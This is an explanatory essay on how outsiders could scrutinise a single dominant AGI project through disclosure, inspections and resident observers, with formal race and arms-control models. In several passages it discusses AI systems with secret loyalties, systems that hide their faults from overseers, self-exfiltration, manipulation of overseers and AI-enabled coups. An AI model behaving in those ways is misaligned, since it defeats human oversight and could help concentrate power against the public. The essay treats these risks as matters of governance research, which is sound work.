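# Disclosure, inspection and resident observers inside a dominant AGI project

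## What a dominant AGI project is and what outsiders could be allowed to see

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability in every area of mental work. A dominant AGI project is a single organisation so far ahead in building it that no rival can check its claims or match its systems in the short run. No such project exists today, since several companies compete at the frontier. One could emerge if a government merged the competitors or if AI that speeds up AI research gave one of them such a lead. Outsiders would then depend on the project to tell them what it had built and what it planned to do next, and it would have some good reasons to tell them little.

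### A company, a national programme or a consortium

The simplest case is a private company that pulls ahead of the others and stays ahead. It is unclear how long its lead would need to last. *AGI and World Government*, a working note from Forethought, a research group that studies the consequences of advanced AI, includes among the possibilities that competitors soon catch up and not much happens. At the opposite extreme, it considers AI progress accelerating so sharply that the first project to succeed becomes a de facto world government without anyone having planned it. In that case, a lead of months might be enough.

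A national programme would put the work under a government. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, analyses a US-run version and points out that it need not nationalise any company. The Defense Production Act lets the executive allocate scarce materials and services and compel companies to accept defence contracts. A programme that used those powers to take up the available computing capacity would in effect stop frontier training everywhere else in the country. She adds that lawyers dispute how far the Act's powers extend, especially if the executive acts without Congress or the courts. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for an AGI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project, the secret wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs.

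The remaining form is a consortium of states. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) discusses whether the world should have such a project and outlines a preferred design.

The choice between these forms matters for disclosure because it determines who the members are, meaning the states, companies or agencies with a formal share in the project and a claim to information about it. A company's members are its investors and partners, and a regulator has legal powers over them. In a national programme, the regulator and the developer work for the same government, which puts the regulator in an awkward position. A consortium's members are states, but the country that hosts the laboratories and staff will learn things from day-to-day operations that the other members learn only from reports.

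### What changes when there is only one

Outsiders can currently learn a good deal about AI without permission. When a company releases a model, academics and rivals test it, and everyone can infer from the results roughly what firms that released nothing can probably do too. Outsiders can't judge a dominant project this way, because it has no close competitor whose products would indicate what it can do.

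Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) sets out the argument most fully. Competitors have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's malpractice, and they sometimes publish safety research to look more responsible than their rivals. If they merged, they would no longer have a reason to do either. The note also argues that a single project could probably install secret loyalties (hidden dispositions in an AI system to serve a particular person or faction) more easily, because fewer independent experts could catch them. A well-designed project could write transparency into its charter, but such checks would, in the note's words, be "a matter of policy, not competitive survival", which makes them easier to drop.

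This is reasoning from what Forethought labels a rough research note, and some of it points the other way. Competition also gives companies a reason to hide things, so a project with no commercial rival would have less reason to do so. Overall, Forethought concludes that centralising Western development could turn out good or bad, but tentatively leans towards bad because of the concentration of power.

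Competition also helps information get out through staff. A researcher who thinks her employer is reckless can resign, join a competitor and keep working at the frontier. If there is only one frontier project, resigning means leaving the field's most important work for good, and if the project is classified, talking about it afterwards may be a crime. Fewer people would probably resign and speak out, though some of those who stayed might complain more loudly inside. Hastings-Woodhouse wants a formal dissent channel for them that must resolve complaints, not just file them, with a surrogate who argues the case so that the complainant stays anonymous. That could help the project's leaders hear bad news, but it wouldn't inform people outside.

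### The gap between internal and released models

A developer can use a model long before selling it, or without ever selling it. Writers on AI governance call this internal deployment. The gap between the best model a developer uses internally and the best one the public can try can be measured in both months and capability. Competition keeps the gap fairly short, since a company that withholds its best model loses customers to one that doesn't. A dominant project would not face this pressure and could let the gap grow for years.

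This gap already exists. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, had three unreleased models that finished training between July and October 2026, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* Most measurement is done on public models. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) drew on evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, their report on how well AI can do AI research, even though they work at METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that gets more inside access than almost anyone.

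Outsiders have reason to care about a model they can't use, partly because some of the worst outcomes don't require a release. Hastings-Woodhouse lists several: a thief could take the model, its own developers could misuse it, or it could copy itself out of the company's control, manipulate its overseers or speed up research beyond the point where people can follow. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) adds that internal use comes before everything the public later sees and influences it. If a company's strongest model helps to design the next one, decisions about that model determine which products will exist and when, and outsiders have no say in them. Existing rules cover internal use badly, partly because the line between exempt "research" and regulated "deployment" is so blurred that a working internal system can count as research. Even specialists know little about how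 companies use their models internally, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a long primer on the subject, acknowledges this large information gap throughout.

### Disclosure, on-site inspection and embedded observers

A dominant project could be required to accept three kinds of outside scrutiny. Disclosure means the project hands over information, on a schedule or when some event triggers it. In an on-site inspection, outsiders visit, on a schedule or at short notice, to check facilities, records or systems. An embedded observer is an outsider who works inside the project continuously and answers to another body.

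Disclosure takes less effort than inspection or resident observers, and it is easier for the project to shape because the project writes the text. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) divides what a developer should report about its internal models into capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. The information would go to the public through documents like the system cards that companies publish alongside a model, and to regulators through private periodic reports. Giving different audiences different amounts of information on different schedules is called tiered disclosure, and nearly every serious proposal includes some version of it.

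OpenAI has already published a report on its internal use of AI. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's AI agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and that the median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October. OpenAI also says the law should require laboratories to publish such indicators. However, readers cannot check the figures, which come from OpenAI itself.

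Hastings-Woodhouse proposes that technical teams in a national programme report at regular intervals, after every set increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms), and whenever a model shows an ability on a predetermined list. When she wrote, OpenAI's threshold for new tests was a twofold increase in effective compute, Anthropic's was fourfold and Google DeepMind's was sixfold. Her model for emergency reports is CRITIC, the American system for urgent intelligence, which in its first year cut the time a critical message took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to under one hour. The reports would go to the project's board, named officials in the executive branch, and the internal audit and risk teams. This list is sensible for running a project, but it leaves out foreign governments and the public.

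Inspection and resident observers exist because a written report can be wrong or selective. For the matters outsiders would most want to know about, the work might be divided among reports, inspections and resident observers as follows.

| Matter | Disclosure could give | An inspection visit could | An embedded observer could |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Test scores, including those of unreleased models | Rerun some of the tests | Notice abilities that the tests missed |
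| Plans | Size, date and purpose of the next training runs | Compare chip and power orders with the stated plan | Hear of a change before anyone writes it down |
| Training runs | Computing power, data sources, what the training rewards | Read logs and count machines | Follow a run while there is still time to stop it |
| Internal use | Which teams use which models, with what permissions | Check access records | See what staff really hand over to the models |
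| Instructions to models | The full text of standing instructions | Compare that text with what runs on the servers | Ask who changed a line, and why |
| Security | Standards and summaries of outside tests | Try the doors and the network controls | See the shortcuts that people take under deadline |
| Incidents | A report within a fixed time | Examine logs and interview staff | Learn of near misses that nobody reported |

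Instructions to models, the least familiar item here, include the standing text that governs how a model behaves and the longer written guidelines that developers train it towards. Publishing all of this would do a project little harm, but it would not rule out a secret loyalty that came from the training data, because such a loyalty would appear in no instruction. To rule that out, somebody has to examine the training itself. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for covert misbehaviour, argues that a third party can examine such sensitive material and publish only its conclusion, which supports the developer's claim without revealing the material. Apollo does this kind of work and would benefit from more of it, but its argument holds as long as readers trust the examiner.

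How much access an embedded observer would have must be negotiated. In November 2026, OpenAI offered terms to its first outside assessors, which the newsletter writer thezvi quotes at length in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. They include access to source code, training data, monitoring systems, versions of models saved partway through training, and conversations with the engineers responsible, depending on what each assessment needs.

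Access of that sort can change what outsiders conclude. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) came out of a temporary investigation in which the reviewers saw the private version of the report and much other internal data. They agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but they also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. Either conclusion would have been hard to support from the public version alone.

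### Three reasons for secrecy

Officials and companies tend to group at least three separate demands for secrecy under the word "security", though each demand forbids different things.

The goal of nonproliferation is to keep dangerous knowledge from spreading to anyone. Such knowledge includes a detailed account of how a model helped testers towards a biological weapon, or an algorithmic secret (an unpublished training method) that would let many more groups build a dangerous system. Even a leak to a university in a friendly country would be a failure, because the goal is the same regardless of who is ahead.

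Weight security protects a model's trained parameters, or weights, because anyone who has them can run the model. The sensitive facts are mostly mundane details such as network layouts, passwords and who has access to which room. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a study by the research organisation RAND, which found that without government help, companies may be unable to stop a determined state from stealing weights. Every observer with a badge and a login gives attackers one more way in, and Forethought observes in a 2024 note that a single project might attract more serious attacks, and sooner, because it would be the richest target available.

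Secrecy on national security grounds protects a country's lead over its rivals and the secrets that the state keeps anyway. The national programme that Hastings-Woodhouse describes has a division that tracks adversaries' progress and prepares plans for military threats, theft of model weights and attempts by insiders to seize power. A government would want to classify nearly all of this work, but other members would very much like to read the plan for dealing with a power grab by insiders.

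In practice, a measure can meet one of these demands without meeting another. Forethought reasons that a merged project would be harder to steal from but a more tempting target. Small groups would mostly fail, which is good for nonproliferation. But China, which has the most resources and would have a stronger motive than before, might be just as likely to succeed, leaving the American lead no safer. The demands also have different implications for who can be admitted. A foreign scientist who reads everything on a locked terminal and copies nothing may pose little risk to weight security, but a government guarding its lead would never admit her.

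Whether it is harmful to reveal why a project's research has sped up depends on the motive for secrecy. The explanation wouldn't help a thief reach the servers, so revealing it doesn't threaten weight security. It would harm national security, because a rival state could copy the method and close the gap, and it would also undermine nonproliferation if the method is cheap enough for many others to use. Anthropic faced this choice about disclosure in November 2026, when it redacted most of the evidence that the reviewers had found most informative for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement by Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of the company, defending the cuts on the grounds that publishing the causes "risks handing out a roadmap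 for others to go faster". He also cited commercial sensitivity, a fourth motive for secrecy that a project with no competitors would find harder to invoke.

### Evidence about a project that does not exist

Nobody has ever run or inspected a dominant AGI project, so all the evidence on how to watch one comes from elsewhere. Arguments can identify considerations for and against openness, but not how much each one matters. Formal models depend on assumptions about what the leader and its rivals want, and those assumptions may be wrong. Field experiments on auditors establish cause and effect, though only in industries where people already know how to measure what they audit. Simulation games put players closer to the right situation, but with nothing real at stake. The Manhattan Project was a dominant secret programme, but a bomb cannot help to design its successor. Arms control provides decades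 of experience with inspectors whose hosts had something to hide, but missiles are large and countable, unlike copied files. Political commissars and party committees show how permanent observers affect an organisation when their job is to check obedience, so they are better evidence of the dangers than of the benefits. Figures on resident inspectors in nuclear plants, banks and fishing fleets bear directly on capture, an inspector's drift towards serving those she inspects. However, those regulators can compare many similar sites and move people between them, which is impossible with a single project. There are few past cases of rivals reacting to a leader's disclosures, and each reaction had several causes. Written rules show what governments have been willing to demand, but not what companies do. Technical trials can prove that an inspection method works on a small scale with a cooperative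 host. The evaluator agreements of 2026 are the closest match, because they involve real developers and real unreleased models. But the developers volunteered, they still compete with one another, and, as Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out, they keep considerable control over what the outsiders see and what reaches the public.

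## The arguments for opening a single project and for keeping it secret

Most writers want a leading AI project to publish some information but not all, and they disagree about which kinds. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an early list: source code, science, data, safety techniques, capabilities and goals. He used two standards, the good of people alive now and the good of all generations counted equally. He thought openness about safety measures and goals was plausibly good by both. Openness about source code and science, and possibly about capabilities, worried him more because it could bring competitors level just as advanced AI arrives. A developer might then lose the race if it used any safety method that slowed its work or reduced performance. Bostrom's uncertainty about capabilities matters because most proposals would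 have a single project disclose them.

### Four things a project could disclose

For a dominant project, a shorter list is enough. The list covers capabilities (what the project's systems can do), plans (what the project will train next, how it will use the result and what aims it will give its models), safety methods (how it tests and restrains models) and training methods (how it makes them).

| The project discloses | Outsiders could | A rival could |
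|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Prepare, and judge whether the safeguards are strong enough | Learn that a result is possible and how far behind it is |
| Plans | Object before a training run begins | Time its own training runs, or sabotage |
| Safety methods | Look for mistakes in them | Adopt them, or look for ways around them |
| Training methods | Search for a secret loyalty | Copy them and catch up |

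The public has little use for training methods, but an auditor looking for a secret loyalty needs them, which is a reason to show them to a few people under strict conditions. Safety methods are usually safer to publish, though some also improve products. For example, training models on people's ratings of their answers began largely as safety research and later helped turn language models into useful chatbots.

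### The case for opening the project

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used to think that openness would intensify the race to AGI and reward whoever cut corners. He explains why he changed his mind in the AI Futures Project's *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He predicts that the leaders of an AGI project will hide their system for months while it automates their research, because they fear a public backlash, faster competitors and a shutdown. He expects that only a few dozen people will check whether the system is trustworthy, and that a similarly small group of executives and White House officials will decide which warnings to take seriously. He also expects hurried work to leave faults in the system, including at least a few that lead it to prevent people from noticing and fixing them. Once a system is more capable than its makers and has wide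 permissions, one such fault could be catastrophic.

He concludes that a secret project will most likely produce a misaligned system (one with goals its makers didn't intend) that the people in charge believe is safe. If the system did work as intended, those people would have unprecedented power over everyone else.

Some evidence supports his prediction of secrecy. *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that OpenAI had GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and that Safe Superintelligence, founded in 2024, intends its first product to be a superintelligence. But delaying a release isn't the same as concealing a system, and companies can have good reasons to delay. OpenAI held back a voice-generating tool for over a year, partly out of caution, and used the time for safety research.

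Kokotajlo also claims that openness would bring 10 to 1,000 times more brainpower to studying the project's models and safety arguments. This is a guess, and a thousand times as many readers wouldn't find a thousand times as many faults, since many of them would find the same ones. But he seems right that a few dozen colleagues who chose the safety methods themselves, and who are working to a deadline, have a motive to believe that those methods work, and that outsiders don't.

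He proposes extensive disclosures. Once the project's systems reached a set score on certain tests, it would publish its best internal results on every capability of interest. At least ten thousand outside researchers would get monitored access to the models it uses internally. The project would maintain a public safety case, a written argument that it is not endangering people, and employees could criticise it in public without asking permission.

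*AI-Enabled Coups*, a Forethought report by Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), concentrates on deliberate seizures of power. Someone who wants to take over a country has always needed many people to cooperate, including soldiers and officials who might refuse. AI systems that can do those people's work would remove this obstacle. A project's leaders might have exclusive access to systems that excel at strategy, hacking or weapons design. They might also build secret loyalties into systems that the army and the civil service later adopt. The report recommends that developers disclose their systems' capabilities, the rules that govern the systems' behaviour and their own use of computing power. It also recommends that auditors look for secret loyalties and that several independent institutions have access to the strongest systems.

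*AI Behind Closed Doors* adds that secrecy would make it harder for governments to prepare. For a decade, outsiders have been able to watch AI improve and extrapolate from the trend. If internal systems take over the research and nobody outside sees the results, governments will lose sight of that trend when they most need to see it. The paper proposes that the developer give capability results, safety measures and usage policies to cleared staff and selected government agencies, a much narrower remedy than Kokotajlo's. That would help a government prepare, but it would do less about concentration of power, because an agency that knows the project's secrets may have the same interest in keeping them.

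### The case for keeping it secret

Leopold Aschenbrenner, another former OpenAI researcher, argues for secrecy in *Lock Down the Labs*, a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects foreign states, above all China, to use every available means to steal model weights and algorithmic secrets. A country that stole the weights of a model able to do AI research could use it immediately, and the leader's advantage would disappear. Algorithmic secrets are even harder to protect, since an employee can pass one on in a short conversation. Aschenbrenner's historical example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who reluctantly withheld a measurement that could have corrected a German error about reactor materials.

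He estimates that these secrets are worth as much to a rival as having 10 to 100 times its computing power. The figure roughly follows from his assumption that better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given result by half an order of magnitude, or about threefold, every year. That compounds to a factor of ten over two years and a hundred over four. However, a rival would fall this far behind only if it discovered nothing on its own, and China has plenty of good AI researchers, so the estimate is better read as an upper limit.

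Aschenbrenner then argues that a lead makes safety possible, because a project with a lead of one or two years could spend an extra six months making its systems safe, whereas one with a lead of one or two months would have to rush. A longer lead does provide that time, but nothing forces a project to spend it on safety. Its leaders might use the time to extend their advantage instead. Kokotajlo predicts that they will use a hidden AGI to build more powerful systems quickly. Outsiders could tell how the project was using its lead only if it disclosed its plans. So even someone who accepts Aschenbrenner's reasons for hiding training methods has a reason to want openness about plans.

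Security measures also reduce the lead they protect. Aschenbrenner wants data centres disconnected from outside networks, researchers who work in secure rooms and accept limits on their freedom to leave, and more than one person to approve any code before it runs. He gives the example of a 10% slowdown, which would take about ten weeks from the lead over two years. *Implications of the AI Security Gap*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says protection against the most capable states would slow both safety and capabilities research "a lot". If that protection halved the speed of research, two years of work would take four, and the project could lose its lead to a rival without such restrictions.

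Another objection is that secrecy may provoke the rivalry it is meant to manage. *Against Aschenbrenner*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's national security framing makes the dangerous world he describes more likely. It draws on work by Nathan Sears, who argues that states failed to deal with existential threats in the twentieth century because they put national defence ahead of humanity's common safety. The objection is plausible, but a Chinese government that already regarded AGI as decisive would compete whatever Americans wrote about it.

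Forethought's note on a single Western project is less certain about the effect on China. If merging the Western companies sped up their work, it might create a lead so wide that China raced less, or alarm China into racing harder. The note recommends work that would help whether there is one project or several, and work to make either arrangement less dangerous, rather than pushing for a merger.

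### Recognising a power grab in preparation

Openness protects against a power grab only if somebody recognises the preparations, and many of them would look like ordinary security. Aschenbrenner thinks that only dozens of people need to know in detail how a given breakthrough works, and he wants the project to isolate and monitor them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* also recommends narrowing access as internal systems become more capable, though it warns that there would be little or no meaningful oversight if only company leaders had access. An observer couldn't tell from a short access list whether the leaders feared spies or wanted the system for themselves. The observer would learn more from finding out whether anyone outside the leadership could read the records of what the leaders asked the system to do.

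Secret loyalties are harder to detect. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes "coup evaluations" that would test whether a system could help with a coup and whether it tends to, but it leaves their design to future research. Any test of ability would probably find that a very capable general system could help. A test of its tendencies could miss a loyalty that appears only when a particular person gives a particular instruction. Kokotajlo is pessimistic for the more basic reason that researchers can neither predict what goals training will produce nor reliably measure them afterwards.

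Instructions are easier to check than training. In 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok 3 found that its standing instructions told it to ignore sources claiming that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation, and *AI Behind Closed Doors* notes that an xAI engineer seemingly confirmed this. An employee with the right access could tell an internal system to serve his own interests. The public couldn't question that system, so an observer would have to read its instructions.

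There may also be no plot to discover. Kokotajlo imagines leaders who fear being tried for reckless decisions if they give up power, and who ask their AI systems how to avoid a trial. A month earlier, an observer would have found nobody planning anything. Observers would therefore do better to watch for conditions that make a power grab easy than to guess at intentions. They could object when leaders exempt themselves from logging, when no team can explain a training run, or when a model's instructions favour a named person. These would sometimes have innocent causes, so observers would need the authority to demand an explanation.

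### What informed outsiders could do

People who learn of a danger may still lack the power to stop it. Kokotajlo admits that his proposals would bring more people into the discussion that informs decisions but leave the decisions themselves to the same small group. He also writes that if a project's leaders confided in the president early and presented secrecy as protection against China, the president would probably regard a later whistleblower as a traitor. The White House could then suppress or discredit the complaint. He thinks that probably no other part of the government could shut the project down without the president's approval.

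That is a strong argument against relying on a single official recipient. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests that in high-stakes cases an agency could veto some of a company's decisions. That would give it real power over a private developer, but in a national programme the agency's head might answer to the person whose conduct was in question. A legislature that controls the budget, or a court that can order the project to stop, would be harder to silence. So would another state that supplies the project's chips, unless the project has stockpiled enough to do without them.

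Outsiders would have more influence while the project still needed something from them. *AI Behind Closed Doors* proposes that governments offer energy, building permits and help with security in exchange for information. Governments could threaten to withhold this support, but the threat weakens once the data centres are running. Speed is also a problem. Kokotajlo estimated that companies usually announce a new capability three to nine months after achieving it. If AI systems are doing the research, several more generations of AI might exist by the time a legislature has held a hearing.

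Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar ask for shared access to capable systems as well as information. An opposition party or a court with a comparable system could analyse the project's claims quickly and defend itself against hacking or propaganda. However, each institution with such a system gives foreign spies another place to steal it from, so this protection against insiders increases the risk of theft.

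### Showing capabilities without revealing methods

The harm from openness depends mainly on whether a project can show what its systems do without revealing how it made them. Rivals can learn little about a project's methods from a test score alone, but they can learn more by combining the score with other facts. Suppose a project publishes a model's score and the amount of computing power used to train it. A rival that would need ten times as much for the same score learns that a method ten times as efficient exists. It still has to find the method, but it now knows that the search is worthwhile. The project could publish the score and give the computing figure only to regulators, although a rival with satellites might estimate that figure from the size of the data centres.

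Letting outsiders use the models is riskier. A rival can copy some of a model's abilities by training its own model on that model's answers, without seeing the weights. If one in a thousand of the ten thousand researchers in Kokotajlo's proposal passed on what they obtained, the project would have ten leaks. Monitoring would limit how much each could take. The proposal also conflicts directly with Aschenbrenner's, under which even the machines that run finished models would be disconnected from outside networks. Researchers would then have to visit the project to use the models. *AI Behind Closed Doors* suggests a similar arrangement for testing before internal use, in which experts would sign confidentiality agreements and, where necessary, work on site in an environment that they could not take anything out of.

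Capabilities are hardest to separate from training methods when outsiders ask for reasons. A statement that research has doubled in speed concerns capabilities, but an explanation of why it doubled may describe a training method. A project can publish the result and withhold the explanation, but the public must then trust whoever saw the explanation.

Kokotajlo thinks that foreign governments would learn little from such disclosures, because their spies will find out about the capabilities anyway and safety cases won't help anyone race faster. Aschenbrenner agrees that the companies are easy to spy on and concludes that they should fix this. If they succeeded, China would learn more from published scores than from spying, and Kokotajlo's reason for thinking the scores harmless would be somewhat weaker. How much openness helps rivals therefore depends partly on what they already know, which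 neither writer can establish by argument. Aschenbrenner predicted in 2024 that American companies would leak the key breakthroughs for AGI to China within two years. The two years are over, and outsiders still can't easily tell whether he was right, because a rival that steals a method and one that discovers it independently can end up with very similar models.

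## Formal models of disclosure, secrecy and inspection

Kokotajlo and Aschenbrenner could only argue about how a rival would react to a leading project's disclosures. Game theorists have tried to calculate the reaction by specifying what each competitor knows and wants, then working out what it would do. The three models that deal most directly with disclosure and inspection give different answers because they start from different assumptions. None was designed for a project without close rivals, so their conclusions apply to such a project only where those assumptions still hold.

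### A race in which near ties are dangerous

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams competing to build the first advanced AI. Each team's capability c, meaning how good it is at building AI, is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

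A team gains at most one point by dropping every precaution, so skill will decide most races if µ is 10, but the most reckless team will usually win if µ is 0.1. The last symbol, e, stands for enmity. Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so when e is 1, a team considers losing to a rival as bad as a disaster.

The paper looks for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. It does this for teams that know no one's capability, not even their own, for teams that know only their own, and for teams that know everyone's. The paper treats the first case as close to the position of AI researchers in 2013, who knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was.

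When all teams have full information, the outcome depends on the best team's lead over the second, Δ. Suppose the leader chooses safety s. The second team can overtake it only by choosing a safety level below s − Δ, so its expected payoff from winning is also below s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, its expected payoff is s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is no more than Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, or s = 1 if Δ/e is larger than 1.

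The table shows the equilibrium rule under each condition for two teams with e = 1 and µ = 2, where x is a team's own capability. It also gives the chance of disaster when the leader has a capability of 1.5 and the second team is close behind at 1.4 or far behind at 0.3, and the average chance over all pairs of capabilities that the model could produce.

| What the teams know | Safety level (at most 1) | Disaster, rival at 1.4 | Disaster, rival at 0.3 | Average |
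|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | µ/(en) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | x/(en − e + 1) | 25% | 25% | 33% |
| Everyone's capability | Δ/e for the leader | 90% | 0% | 42% |

With private information, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.75 against every rival, because any rival might be strong. With public information, a lead of 0.1 allows a safety level of only 0.1, while a lead of 1.2 allows complete safety. Public information therefore makes this leader more careful if its lead is above 0.75 and less careful if it is below. Small leads are common enough that public information raises the average risk.

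The claim in the paper's abstract that the danger increases the more teams know is too strong. Public information can be safer than private information when enmity is low and skill matters little. If e and µ are both 0.5, the formulas give an average risk of 78% with private information and 67% with public information, although complete ignorance is still safest, at 50%.

A dominant project resembles the case with the large lead, in which publicity removes the risk. But the leader's own disclosures contribute nothing to that result. A rival with a capability of 0.3 would score 0.3 even with no precautions, while the leader scores 0.5 with complete safety. Once the leader knows how weak the rival is, it can be careful without risking its lead, and the rival needn't learn anything. In this model, a project with a large lead has a reason to gather intelligence on its competitors but no reason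 to publish.

### When a weaker competitor can win by luck

Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, change one main thing, which is that the better score no longer always wins. Their competitors are two states, i and j. Each has a capability x between 0 and µ and chooses a safety level s, which gives it a performance k = x − s. They write enmity as η (eta). The chance that state i wins is

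P(i wins) = exp(m·kᵢ) / [exp(m·kᵢ) + exp(m·kⱼ)]

where exp is the exponential function and m is what they call decisiveness. If m is 0, the race is a coin toss. As m grows, the better performer wins more and more reliably, until the model turns into the earlier one. A state whose performance is 0.1 higher than its rival's wins 52% of the time when m is 1, 65% when m is 6 and 88% when m is 20. The authors expect m to be low in a new field, where researchers have to search through many ideas, and high where the next step improves on a known technology.

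When m is close to 0, cutting corners gains a state almost nothing, so both are careful and publicity makes no difference. For higher values the authors rely on simulation. With µ at 1.44 and η at 0.9, revealing capabilities lowers the risk when m is below 6 and raises it when m is above 6. The switching point has no simple general formula. However, one exists for the extreme case in which the better performer always wins. If µ is at least η + 1, public information is then riskier than private information when

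µ > [(η + 1)² + η²] / 3η

(Emery-Xu and colleagues print a cube in place of the first square, but the 2013 model's formulas give a square.) The threshold is 1.67 when η is 0.5 and 2.47 when η is 0.2. So when rivals are less hostile, skill has to matter more before publicity does harm.

Luck changes the answer because it makes near ties less dangerous. When the states are exactly tied and information is public, the equations imply that both choose a safety level of 2/(ηm), up to a maximum of 1. If η is 0.9 and m is 6, the safety level is 0.37 and the chance of disaster is 63%, compared with 100% in the 2013 model. Luck also lowers the risk when information is private, but more slowly, because a little luck barely changes a typical state's chance of winning and so gives the state little reason to add precautions.

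The authors' conclusion that publicity prevents weak states from cutting corners is only partly true in their own model. With the same values, a state that knows it is hopelessly behind chooses a safety level of about 0.27, lower than when the states are tied. The race becomes safe because that state almost never wins and the leader can take full precautions.

That is good enough if only the winner's system can do harm. In an extension of the model, the winner's precautions count for a share γ (gamma) of overall safety, and the loser's count for the rest. As γ falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk rises, partly because each state benefits less from its own caution and partly because the loser tends to be more reckless. A desperate competitor that experiments with dangerous systems would therefore remain a problem for a dominant project even if it never caught up.

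All these results compare a world where both states' capabilities are public with one where neither's are. As the authors acknowledge, the states cannot choose to disclose or spy, so the model does not cover a leader that publishes while its rivals stay silent. The paper also gives four historical illustrations, one for each combination of a large or small gap with public or private information, but one case per combination is too few to test the model.

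### Detecting cheating without exposing the inspected side

The race models contain no inspectors. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models a state's choice of whether to admit them. In the model, state B can build new weapons, and state A can respond by attacking, imposing sanctions or arming as well. Both would save money if B agreed not to arm and A gave it a better settlement of their disputes in return.

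In each period, B decides whether to admit monitors and whether to arm in secret. An attempt to arm costs k and succeeds within the period with probability λ (lambda). If it succeeds, A finds out immediately, but B already has the weapons. If it fails, A detects the attempt with probability τ (tau), which is higher when B admits monitors than when A relies on spies and satellites. Both states value a payoff next period at a fraction δ (delta, the discount factor) of the same payoff now.

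The agreement has to deter B from cheating, which requires

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

S is the value that the agreement creates, which is everything the two states share under it minus what each would get if it collapsed. G is how much better off B would be with the new weapons than if A caught and punished it. The left-hand side is the reward for complying that B can expect to lose if it makes a secret attempt, and the right-hand side is what B can expect to gain from the attempt after paying for it. Better detection increases the left-hand side. The lowest value of τ that satisfies the inequality, τ_min, is what Coe and Vaynman call the transparency requirement.

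The agreement also has to be safe for B, because monitors who look for weapons will notice weaknesses too. This security requirement is

1 + δW(τ) − k + δ[λN + (1 − λ)V] ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

W(τ) is what A could get from a conflict after monitoring B at level τ. N is what B could get from a conflict once armed, and V is what it would get without an agreement or new weapons. The issues in dispute are worth 1 in each period, so the right-hand side is their total value over time. In words, what A could gain by attacking an exposed B, plus what B could gain by shutting the monitors out and arming, must not exceed what the agreement has to share out. The more the monitors see, the larger W becomes, so there is a highest safe level of monitoring, τ_max. Unless spies and satellites are good enough by themselves, an agreement is possible only if

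τ_min ≤ τ_max

If monitoring revealed nothing except whether B was arming, some level of monitoring would always support an agreement, however tempting it was to cheat. The obstacle is that monitors also pick up other information.

Coe and Vaynman test the theory on three sets of negotiations, covering arms races that account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count. They failed to agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections, and Britain feared inspectors would discover how low its stocks had fallen. Iraq obstructed inspectors after 1991 largely because the places where it might have hidden weapons also protected Saddam Hussein from coups. The United States and the Soviet Union couldn't agree on a missile freeze in 1964, but they agreed on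 limits in the SALT I talks once satellites could check compliance. They eventually banned intermediate-range missiles after replacing a proposal for inspections "anytime anywhere" with a narrower one.

The cases fit the theory well, but the authors judge how severe the trade-off was largely from what officials said about it, and officials who don't want an agreement tend to find inspections dangerous. In the 1980s Soviet leaders decided that their military had exaggerated the risks. They may have accepted the missile treaty because of that reassessment, or reassessed the risks because they wanted a treaty.

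### Training records that show both compliance and method

Suppose the members of an international AI project forbid it to train any model above a certain size without their consent. Records of its chips and the hours they ran would reveal a large training run but little about how the run was done. But the project could pass off a forbidden run as ordinary use of finished models. To rule this out, inspectors would want the code, the data and the logs of intermediate results, which a competitor would also need to copy the training method. Coe and Vaynman describe such secrets as "colocated" with what inspectors have to check.

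Suppose the members need an 80% chance of detecting a forbidden run to be sure of deterring one, and that chip counts give them 50% and complete records 95%. Suppose also that the project's leaders think any access that gives more than a 60% chance would reveal the method. Then τ_min is 0.8 and τ_max is 0.6, so no agreement is possible. The members could accept a lower chance of detection if they made cheating less rewarding, for example by promising the project more support for good behaviour. They could also look for a kind of inspection that reveals less about the method for the same chance of detection, which would raise τ_max.

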